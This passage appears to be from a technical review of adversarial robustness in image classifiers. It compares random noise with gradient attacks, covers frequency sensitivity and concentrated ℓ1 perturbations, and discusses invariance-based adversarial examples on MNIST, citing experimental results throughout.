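With 150,528 dimensions and noise up to ten times as long as the margin, this probability is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even at a hundred times the margin, it is at most about 1 in 3,700.

In tests on real networks, a gradient attack could change ResNet-50's answer on 94.2% of the ImageNet images tried. For each of these images, the researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial one they had found. Only 2.5% of the images changed label under any of the draws, and only 1.4% did for VGG-19. Random noise changed labels more often on CIFAR-10, where the images have only 3,072 values. In networks that separate two classes, the median share of vulnerable images whose label changed was 0.17% with noise up to twice as long as the attack, 2.6% at five times and 40.6% at ten times.

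The ImageNet failures are rare, but still far more common than the formula predicts. The same is true on CIFAR-10, where noise ten times the margin would cause errors on only about 2 images in 10,000 if the boundary were flat. Part of the excess probably arises because the attack finds only an upper bound on the margin. If the true margins were a third shorter, a flat boundary would produce roughly the 40% that Sutton and colleagues saw. Explaining the ImageNet excess this way would require much larger errors in the margins of the affected images, so curved boundaries may well contribute. The flat model correctly predicts that random noise does less harm than an adversarial change of equal size, but it overstates the difference.

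### How wide the failure region is

One successful perturbation proves that an error exists at that distance, but it doesn't show how many others of the same size would succeed. Rossolini measured this for six attacks on four networks, using 2,000 ImageNet images.

One experiment compared attacks on ResNet-50 with plain random search. The search tried up to 700,000 random perturbations of a fixed size per image, and an image counted as broken if any of them fooled the network. Random search broke far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large budgets, where the two were comparable.

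His main measure, directional perturbation risk, covers the ground between the attack and pure noise. It works as follows:

1. Run an attack and record its direction v, scaled to a length of 1.
2. Draw random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every input value, and add κ times v.
3. Rescale the result to the same norm as the original attack, and check whether the network misclassifies the image.
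4. Repeat 256 times and record the share of errors.

The concentration parameter κ sets the mix of noise and attack. At κ = 0 the perturbation is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. Rossolini uses κ* = D^(1/4) as a reference point, where D is the number of input values, and describes it as convenient rather than optimal or universal. For ImageNet, κ* is about 19 and the noise has a length of about √D, or 388, so the noise still dominates. The average cosine between these mixtures and the attack is about 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees.

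At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, where 20-step PGD fools ResNet-50 on every image and FGSM on 92.9%, only 1.5% of the mixtures around PGD's direction at κ* cause an error, against 9.4% around FGSM's. The other networks show the same pattern at this budget:

| Model | Errors near PGD | Errors near FGSM | κ for 25% errors, PGD | κ for 25% errors, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 9.4% | 244 | 52 |
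| VGG-16 | 1.9% | 13.0% | 203 | 38 |
| WideResNet-101 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 296 | 67 |
| ViT-B | 0.9% | 4.5% | 379 | 114 |

The last two columns show how closely a perturbation must align with the attack direction for a quarter of the samples to fail. On ResNet-50, this happens at an average angle of about 58 degrees from the PGD direction (κ = 244) and about 82 degrees from the FGSM direction (κ = 52). Errors therefore occur over a much wider range of angles around the FGSM direction.

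PGD succeeds more often than FGSM but marks a narrower region. Success requires only one wrong point, however isolated, and PGD is good at finding isolated points because its later steps correct for the slope at points along its own path. A perturbation that is mostly noise does not pass through those points, so the corrections do not help it. FGSM relies on the slope at the original image, which is more likely to remain a fair guide for noisy perturbations that start there. Under ℓ∞, more PGD steps did narrow the region. On ResNet-50 at 4/255, the error rate near the attack fell from 2.6% after 5 steps to 1.5% after 20.

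Rossolini also built an attack designed to find wide regions, which averages the gradient over ten noisy points around its current direction at each step. On ResNet-50, it succeeded on 99.0% of the images, with errors in 10.6% of the mixtures. The preference for width reduced the success rate more on ViT-B, where the attack succeeded on 78.2% of the images, compared with 99.7% for PGD.

When normal noise is rescaled to an ℓ∞ size of 4/255, only its most extreme value reaches 4/255, and most values are far smaller. With 150,528 values, the noise has less than a quarter of the ℓ2 length of an FGSM perturbation with the same ℓ∞ size. Some of the gap between attack and noise in the ℓ∞ tests may therefore come from length rather than direction. The ℓ2 tests avoid this problem and show the same pattern. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of the images, with errors in 5.3% of the mixtures,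 and FGSM succeeded on 80.1%, with errors in 11.7%. The two attacks differ less than they do under ℓ∞, but each still differs greatly from near-random noise. Tests on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

### Worst-case attacks and ordinary noise

Safety engineers often use adversarial attacks as a cautious test for systems that no one is attacking. If no perturbation within a size limit can fool the model, then no random perturbation within that limit can either. But people disagree about what a successful attack implies.

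Worst-case results may matter very little for ordinary noise. In his guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Xingyu Zhao (2025) argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody intends harm. Safety standards set acceptable rates of failure, so the probability that a random perturbation causes an error need only stay below a threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise calls adversarial training overly conservative and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. Rossolini's results partly support this view. At low κ, the high-risk images were mostly ones on which the network already had low confidence, while confident predictions mostly survived, even though an attack might break them. Rossolini would keep attacks and report perturbation risk beside their success rates.

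Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, closely link adversarial examples to errors in random noise. For a linear model, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each value causes 1% errors, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, that noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images are. Ford and colleagues tested several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that most images were close to the linear prediction. They conclude that adversarial examples can be explained without a strangely shaped boundary, and that a model cannot be secure while it still makes errors in noise.

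This is compatible with the calculation by Sutton and colleagues, because both use the same flat boundary but add different amounts of noise. With a margin of 0.23, noise of 0.1 per value causes errors 1% of the time. Noise of 0.02 per value causes them about once in 10³⁰ times, even though this weaker noise is still nearly five times as long as the attack. An engineer therefore has to measure the camera's noise, because a successful attack at 0.23 matters if the noise is at the stronger level but hardly matters if it is at the weaker one.

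Real-world noise also may not be random in every pixel. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy under added noise and blur but lowered it under fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary model. Training on random noise also lowered accuracy there. A related problem is that a failure probability depends on the assumed distribution of perturbations. The method in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) searches a permitted set of distributions for the one that gives the lowest robustness, which restores some of the caution of a worst-case test.

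In training experiments, robustness to attacks carries over to random perturbations more than the reverse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Methods aimed at random perturbations kept that accuracy higher but left models less robust to attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the worst-case robustness from simply training on random perturbations as near zero, whereas Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks. The findings may differ because the attacks had different budgets. If training doubles a margin from 0.2 to 0.4, an attack with a budget of 0.3 will no longer succeed, but one with a budget of 1 still will.

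Security researchers answer any argument from probability by pointing out that an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation. Sutton and colleagues call a model "probabilistically stable" when noise almost never triggers its errors, and warn that this makes the weakness dangerous because random testing will not reveal it. If noise causes an error on one image in a million, a system that processes a million images a day makes about one such error daily, which its operator may be able to accept. An attacker who can compute gradients may cause an error on nearly every image. Zhao also separates the two cases, using worst-case tests for security and failure probabilities for reliability. This separation is less clear when an attacker has only partial control. By the √(d/m) rule, an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the margin.

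## Which features and image regions the change touches

The √(d/m) rule assumes that the directions available to the attacker are chosen at random, but real restrictions are rarely random. A sticker covers one spot in a scene, and fog alters the broad pattern of light and dark more than the fine detail. The harm from such a change depends heavily on which features of the image it alters.

Suppose a small change to a dog's ear in a photograph changes a network's output from "dog" to "cat". The network may rely on that part of the image to recognise dogs, it may have learned a feature people would call an ear, or those pixels may only be an easy place to cause an error. Any of these can be true without the others, and the changed output alone doesn't show which are. For example, a network can rely on a texture that nobody notices, and a region can be easy to exploit because the network's confidence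 there was already low.

### A task with one useful feature

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built an artificial task whose only useful feature they knew. Each input has 100 dimensions. A feature of size 5 along one direction separates the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 directions contain only noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation then mixes the directions, so no single input value carries the feature.

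They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples, and it classified every test example correctly. They then measured the margins of 1,000 examples with a minimum-norm attack that could use only certain directions:

| Directions open to the attack | Median ℓ2 margin | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.50 | 1.74 to 3.22 |
| All 99 other directions together | 12.36 | 4.85 to 31.60 |
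| A random 3-dimensional subspace | 27.90 | 17.21 to 80.61 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace at right angles to the useful direction | 102.0 | 30.68 to 229.5 |

An attacker who may use only the useful direction needs a perturbation one fifth as long as that needed by an attacker who may use all the other 99 directions. The two small subspaces have the same number of dimensions, but the margin in the one that overlaps slightly with the useful direction is less than a third of the margin in the other.

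A long enough change along the noise directions still flips the network's prediction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that even a linear classifier trained on a finite sample would behave this way, because its boundary would be slightly tilted. A flat boundary tilted by about 11 degrees would produce roughly the first two medians in the table.

This is good evidence that the network relies on the feature, because the data contained nothing else it could use. The experiment cannot test the role of meaning, because the feature is an abstract direction that no person would recognise.

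### Moving the features in real images

Because nobody has a complete list of the useful features in photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are broad, gradual variations, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies are fine detail that alternates from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform, a standard calculation, breaks any image into a sum of such patterns, so an attack can be limited to one band of frequencies.

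For ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small network on handwritten digits, margins were short at low frequencies and long at high ones, while for a network trained on CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies. The differences disappeared when the researchers used random directions instead of frequencies, presumably because each random direction mixes a little of every feature.

To test whether the pattern came from the design of the networks rather than from the data, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. On ImageNet and the digits, the short margins moved to the high frequencies along with the information. The new curves did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the design may still play some part.

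A second intervention removed features from the CIFAR-10 training images by keeping only a 16-by-16 block of the 32-by-32 frequency coefficients. A network trained on these filtered images had long margins in the missing bands and still classified 89.7% of the test images correctly. A network already trained on the full images started with short high-frequency margins, but these became long after a few more epochs of training on the filtered images, where the high frequencies carried no information.

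Together, the two interventions support the claim that training data causally affects decision boundaries, because the researchers changed only the data and the boundaries changed with it. But both interventions altered whole bands at once, so they do not identify which features the networks used within a band.

Adversarial training also changes a network's margins. On ImageNet, it lengthened them most at high frequencies, even though the ordinary network's margins there were already much longer than the perturbations used in training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to training's sensitivity to the exact positions of the examples. Shifting the examples slightly in some directions can make the network stop responding to other directions.

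### Adding one wave at a time

A simpler way to compare features is to add the same pattern to every image. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, added a single wave, a regular pattern of stripes or checks with one frequency. They compared it with random noise under the same ℓ∞ limit and recorded the share of predictions that changed:

| Network and data | ℓ∞ limit | Random noise | Single wave |
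|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 8.1% | 82.3% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 10/255 | 11.5% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10/255 | 8.5% | 38.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20/255 | 16.1% | 68.5% |

If the noise is uniform within the limit, the wave's ℓ2 norm is about a fifth larger than the noise's. That difference is too small to explain the gap, because even doubling the noise on ResNet-50 changed only 16.1% of its predictions.

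The wave did not depend on the image, whereas gradient attacks usually tailor the perturbation to each one. On ImageNet, one frequency also worked for all the networks, so many images and networks share this sensitivity.

Tsuzuku and Sato argue that convolution makes networks sensitive to certain frequencies. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a wave that enters the layer leaves it at the same frequency but stronger or weaker. The changes in strength multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers makes one wave 1.3 times stronger and leaves another unchanged, the first ends up almost 14 times stronger than the second. The proof assumes linear layers and images whose edges wrap around, and real networks do not meet these assumptions. But experiments support the explanation, because multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, mostly lacked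 these sensitive frequencies.

This is compatible with the swapped-frequency experiment, because convolution can explain why whole waves disturb a network so effectively while the training data influence which frequencies it responds to.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used the single-wave test to map how sensitive a network is to each frequency. They added one frequency's wave at a time to the test images, with a random sign and a fixed ℓ2 norm, and recorded the error rate. Each frequency is a point on the map, coloured by its error rate, with the lowest frequency at the centre. Because every wave has the same norm, ℓ2 size cannot explain the differences in colour.

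On CIFAR-10, perturbations with a norm of 4 caused an ordinary network to make many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest. In a related test using random noise with a norm of 8, limited to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

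On ImageNet, some waves could lower accuracy to below 30% at a norm of 15.7 and to below 10% at a norm of 24, although people could still recognise the pictures.

The maps suggest why adversarial training helps with noise but hurts with fog, as Ford and colleagues had found. Yin and colleagues tested both networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted test images, and averaged over five levels of severity. These are the error rates:

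| Test images | Frequencies most affected | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 3.7% | 12.8% |
| Fog | low | 10.0% | 27.4% |
| Reduced contrast | low | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Shot noise | high | 32.3% | 17.3% |
| Gaussian blur | high | 27.3% | 17.9% |

The corruptions differ in size, so only the comparison between the two networks is informative. Fog added about 6 points to the ordinary network's error and 15 to the adversarially trained network's, whereas shot noise added 29 and 4. Reduced contrast fits the explanation less well, because it added more to the ordinary network's error (14 points) than to the adversarially trained network's (10). The adversarially trained network still scored worse on low-contrast images because it was already less accurate on unaltered ones.

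Frequency also completely failed to predict one result. Training a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog made it more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Although their frequency content matches, fog and the noise change a picture in different ways, and robustness to the noise did not carry over to fog.

The heat maps seem to contradict the margins in *Hold me tight!*, but the two tests differ. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks are most robust to perturbations at the lowest frequencies, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the shortest ImageNet margins at low frequencies. The heat maps test one preset wave at a time, whereas a minimum-norm attack searches a whole frequency band for the best mixture for each image. Yin and colleagues expect that such a search at low frequencies would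 easily find errors. Their ImageNet map also covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies of a 224-by-224 image, so it leaves out the highest frequencies, where the margins were longest.

For the same reason, a filter that removes high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, is a poor defence. It blocks some perturbations, but an attacker can search for others in the frequencies that remain.

Researchers still use heat maps to find weaknesses that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) applied them to pruned networks, which had 90% of their weights removed to make them smaller and faster. An established pruning method called HAP lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only from 96.1% to 95.8%. But when a single wave was added to the images, the pruned network's error was higher than the unpruned network's by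 10.5% at low frequencies and 3.5% at high ones. With the paper's own method, the increases were 1.9% and 0.1%. These increases are relative, so a 10% increase would raise an error rate from 20% to 22%.

*FastDINOv2* (2025) used heat maps to check a faster way of training DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. The model trained this way made fewer errors than the original over much of the frequency spectrum but more at mid-to-high frequencies, a trade-off that a single average would have hidden.

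### Features that people cannot see

A heat map shows which frequencies can cause errors, but not whether the network uses them to recognise anything, because a strong wave might drown out the features it does use. The filtering experiment on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that a network relies on the information, since the boundary disappeared when filtering removed it.

Models can also use features that people can't see. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images with nearly everything but the highest frequencies removed. The images looked almost blank to people, but the models still classified more than half of them correctly. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the images looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%.

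These models could use only what the filter left, so the test shows that the information exists but not that a normally trained model uses it. The result still weakens the assumption that a sensitive direction must correspond to a feature a person would identify.

### Where to spend a fixed total

Frequencies extend across the whole picture, but an attacker can also choose where in the picture to make the change. Under an ℓ1 budget, the total change is fixed, so the attacker can change some pixels more only by changing others less.

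Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, studied this choice with adversarially trained models. Their attacks could change the input values by up to 4/255 on average (the ℓ1 budget) and any single value by up to about 12/255. On a linear model, the best attack under these limits would change the third of the values with the steepest gradients by the full 12/255 and no others. Standard attacks were far less selective, putting about 11% of the total change on the most important tenth of the pixels, where an even spread would put 10%.

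The new method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the correct label's score on the unaltered image, and use its magnitude at each pixel as a map of importance.
2. Run a gradient attack with an extra term that rewards change at pixels of above-average importance and penalises it elsewhere.
3. Set the strength of that term with a weight, λ. At λ = 0 the map has no influence.

The map alters the attack's preferences but not the set of permitted perturbations. The table gives the success rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, along with the share of the total change that fell on the most important tenth of the pixels:

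| λ | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, share | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.35 | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 29.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 24.5% |
| 1.0 | 14.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% | 25.7% |

At λ = 0.35, success doubled on CIFAR-10 and rose by 16.8 points on ImageNet. These figures are slightly optimistic, because one can pick this λ only after seeing the results. Settings chosen beforehand on 100 other images gave success rates of 19.6% on CIFAR-10 (λ = 0.5) and 36.8% on ImageNet (λ = 0.2).

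At higher values of λ, the change became more concentrated but the attack became less successful, especially on CIFAR-10. With a limit of about 12/255 per value and an average of 4/255, a tenth of the pixels can hold only about 30% of the total change, so at λ = 1 the CIFAR-10 attack had changed the most important tenth by almost as much as the limit allows. The permitted perturbations were the same at every λ, so the decline in success comes from how the attack searches among them. The extra term probably causes the decline by rewarding any change at an important pixel, whether or not that change still pushes the model towards an error.

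### Was the size really fixed?

The attacks had the same limit on ℓ1 size, and the guided attack used slightly less of it than the standard ones. But averaged over the models tested, the guided attack's perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 16.8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.5/255 for a standard attack with the same loss. On ImageNet, the figures were 16.9/255 and 13.3/255. Two measures of perceptual difference were also higher for the guided attack.

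Concentrating the change also increases its ℓ2 size. If a third of the values change by 12/255 instead of all of them changing by 4/255, the ℓ1 size stays the same but the ℓ2 size grows by 73%. The guided attack also concentrated its changes, though less than in this example. It does more harm with a perturbation that is equal in ℓ1 size but larger in ℓ∞ size.

Shirian and Vadaei ran controls that partly separate location from concentration. They shuffled the importance map, so that the attack favoured arbitrary pixels just as strongly, and they also reversed it:

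| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Correct | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the shuffled map achieved about two fifths of the improvement, so distributing the change unevenly helps even when the locations are arbitrary. The rest of the improvement appears to depend on where the change is made. The reversed map, which steered change away from the important pixels, is harder to interpret. It was no better than no map on ImageNet, but it did as well as the shuffled map on CIFAR-10.

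The researchers also adapted a stronger attack, APGD-L1, a version of APGD designed for ℓ1 budgets, to the same limits. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it succeeded against the same model 69.0% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the guided attack. The standard attacks had therefore missed many perturbations that would have worked, and the map improved their results by partly correcting this poor search.

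The results show that some pixels are easier to exploit than others, and that a simple gradient helps find them. It's unclear whether these pixels belong to meaningful objects, because the map of them comes from the model and nobody compared it with what people see in the pictures.

Modas's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), offers some evidence of such a link. He computed perturbations that alter very few pixels and found that the locations of those pixels correlated with semantic features of the images. He describes the correlation as qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often the altered pixels fall on the object. Modas also notes that classifiers can rely on the background, and so may label a fish on a grass field as a rabbit. People can see the grass, but it has nothing to do with the correct label.

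### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes at a few pixels?

If concentration helps an attack, limiting concentration should weaken the attack. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by keeping the total ℓ1 budget fixed while lowering the cap on any single value in the perturbation. They used three attacks on six ordinary models, for 18 combinations.

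In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less on its largest single change. At the tightest such cap in each case, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate while its largest single change fell by 80%. On ResNet-50, APGD-L1 succeeded on 89.0% of the ImageNet images with no cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

When the change to each pixel was capped, the attacks adapted by using other pixels. On a CIFAR-10 network, an attack with a cap of 16/255 throughout its search succeeded 92.2% of the time. When the researchers ran the same attack without the cap and reduced its largest changes to 16/255 afterwards, it succeeded only 46.7% of the time. The reduction also made the total perturbation smaller, so the two perturbations differ in size, but the comparison shows how much an attack gains when it can change other pixels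 instead.

This seems to conflict with the benefit of importance maps, but the two studies allowed perturbations of very different sizes. An average change of 4/255 per value over a 224-by-224 colour image adds up to about 2,360 in ℓ1, whereas Shirian and colleagues allowed a total of 20. Even if no value can change by more than 4/255, an attacker can reach a total of 20 by changing 1,275 of the 150,528 values.

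The capped attacks still concentrated their changes on a small share of the image's values. In a comparison of capped and uncapped perturbations of equal ℓ1 size on ResNet-50, the cap reduced the largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale. It raised the effective number of altered values, which gives more weight to larger changes, from 215 to 1,770, or about 1% of the image. An attack can succeed without drastic changes to single pixels, but this does not mean that it could spread its changes evenly over the image.

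Some success rates rose with a tighter cap. On the transformer ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded 63.5% of the time with no cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. This is another sign that the search was imperfect, so the 97% figure compares each attack with its own uncapped result, not with the worst case.

Adversarially trained models varied much more. APGD-L1 kept 96.6% of its low success rate under a cap of 32/255 against a model trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, but it needed to run without a cap to meet the 95% standard against two models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. This makes sense if ℓ∞ training protects a model against small changes everywhere and leaves it exposed to large changes in a few places. But a different ℓ1 attack was just as successful against one of those two models under a cap of 4/255 as without one, so the result may partly depend on the attack.

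### Foreground, background and borders

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel its own label, such as "road" or "person", so an attack can target only part of the output. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, compared attacks that raised the loss only on foreground pixels, only on background pixels or on all pixels, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Raising only the foreground loss did more damage than raising the loss on the whole image.

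The effect also depended on the model's confidence in each pixel. Attacking the loss on pixels that the model had classified correctly with a confidence of 1 had almost no effect. The vulnerable pixels had lower confidence, and such pixels tend to lie near object borders, in complex textures or on small objects.

The researchers used these findings to design an attack called EroSeg. It first targets correctly classified pixels with a confidence below 0.8, then raises the threshold at each step to include more stable ones. It also gives foreground pixels more weight. The idea is that segmentation models use a pixel's neighbours to correct its classification, so errors in low-confidence pixels can spread.

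The study measures damage by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, one of the two models had an mIoU of 76.2% without an attack, 8.6% after ten steps of PGD, and below 3% after ten steps of EroSeg.

These results concern which errors the attack targets, not which pixels it changes. An attack on the foreground loss can still alter background pixels, because the model's label for each pixel depends on a wide area around it. The experiments therefore do not show that perturbing the foreground does more harm than perturbing the background by the same amount.

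The mIoU measure may also favour foreground attacks, because it gives each class equal weight however few pixels the class covers. PASCAL VOC has 20 object classes and one background class, so an attack that spoils the small objects can lower mIoU greatly even if it leaves a large background intact.

The stability of the most confident pixels also has two possible explanations. They may have large margins, or rounding may hide their gradients, as it did in the ballot reader. Changing the loss could show which explanation is correct.

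The simplest explanation is that pixels with lower confidence are easy to exploit because a smaller perturbation is enough to change the model's answer there. The model need not rely on borders to recognise objects, or treat them as special in any way, for this to be true. One could test the effect of location itself by keeping the loss the same and letting the attack alter only the foreground in one run and only an equal number of background pixels in another.

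## Equal distances that do and do not change what the image shows

A picture of a dog with a slightly altered ear still shows a dog, but another change of the same size may make it show something else and so change the correct answer.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares changes of equal ℓ2 size to ImageNet photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes one photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. In another photograph, replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry is a change of 22, and noise of that size leaves the crab recognisable. A good classifier should change its answer only when the fruit replaces the animal.

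### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr and colleagues define the two possible errors using a labelling oracle O, which gives the true label of any input. In practice, the oracle is a group of people, who can also assign an image to a "garbage class", ⊥, if it shows nothing they can label. Let x be an image that the model f classifies correctly, and let x* be a changed version within a distance ε of x.

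- A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the model's answer, so f(x*) ≠ f(x). Researchers usually assume that the true label stays the same.
- An invariance-based adversarial example changes the true label to another valid one, but the model's answer stays the same. Here O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and f(x*) = f(x).

The panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" is a sensitivity-based example. In an invariance-based example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but some robust models still label it "3". Both errors can also occur with text, since one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt.

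A single model can make both errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an artificial task in which a model classifies points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The model computes each point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, yet it classifies nearly all test points correctly.

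An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ten missing coordinates. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the model places it on the inner one. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the missing coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The model's answer then stays the same when it should change. A test that counts only changed answers would find no errors on the inner sphere.

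### The smallest change that alters the true label

For an image x with the true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

ε* is like the margin, but it uses people's judgement instead of the model's decision. For the goldfinch, ε* is at most 19 in ℓ2, because the pineapple edit has that size.

A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. The ℓ2 norm fails this test, because noise of size 25 would presumably still leave a recognisable goldfinch, while the pineapple is only 19 away. Anyone who trains a model to be robust within a budget ε therefore faces a dilemma:

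- If ε is below ε*, the training does not cover every harmless change. The model may overreact to noise of size 25.
- If ε is above ε*, the training covers some changes that alter the true label. A model that is fully robust up to a size of 20 must answer "goldfinch" for the pineapple.

Too small a budget may not cause an error, since the model may still handle larger harmless changes correctly, but too large a budget always causes one if the model is fully robust. Choosing a budget is harder because ε* varies between images, while a standard budget is the same for a whole dataset. A budget that is safe for a close-up of a bird may be too large for a picture in which the bird is small.

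### Why a perfect distance is as hard as the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that constructing a perfectly aligned distance, which would avoid the dilemma, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

An aligned distance for handwritten digits is enough to build a perfect classifier. The classifier stores one labelled example of each digit, measures the distance from a new image to all ten, and gives the image the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is closer than any other stored digit, and the same holds for every other digit, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

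The lemma rules out an easy way to find a perfect distance, but an imperfect one could still be useful. Alignment is also very strict, since it requires photographs of a goldfinch in flight and a goldfinch on a branch to be closer to each other than either is to a copy of itself edited to show a pineapple. A defence might need only a distance that correctly ranks small edits of the same photograph, and the proof does not show that finding one is equally hard.

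### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested the dilemma on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which models had achieved strong robustness.

Their automated method does not use the model. It slightly rotates, shifts and resizes training images of other digits to find one that closely matches the original. It then changes the original to look more like that image, within a limit. For ℓ0, it also removes changes that are not needed to show the new digit. The researchers made 100 such images for each norm, and one of them also edited 50 images by hand.

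Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, these were the success rates:

| Limit on the change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automated ℓ0 method succeeded on 55% of the images, changing an average of 26 of the 784 pixels when it did. The human labelers all agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

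Given the gap between 37% and 88%, the automated search seems to have missed many changes that would have worked. ε* is therefore within the 0.4 limit for most digits, and perhaps nearly all.

Other researchers had certified a model at exactly that limit, meaning they had proved mathematically that, for 87% of the test images, no perturbation within the limit could change the model's answer from the original label. On the automated examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

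These figures match the shares of images that people had not relabelled, 63% and 12%. The model agreed with people where the digit had stayed the same and disagreed where it had changed. The proof is correct, but it also guarantees the same answer for images where the answer should change.

### More robustness, less agreement with people

Other models showed the same trade-off. The next table lists each model's robust accuracy under ordinary attacks at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 and the share of relabelled digits to which the model gave the same new label as people did. ABS is a defence that compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white.

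| Model | Robust accuracy | Agreement on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The last column is based on only about 21 images, so small differences in it mean little. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the models trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Even models trained to be robust to changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

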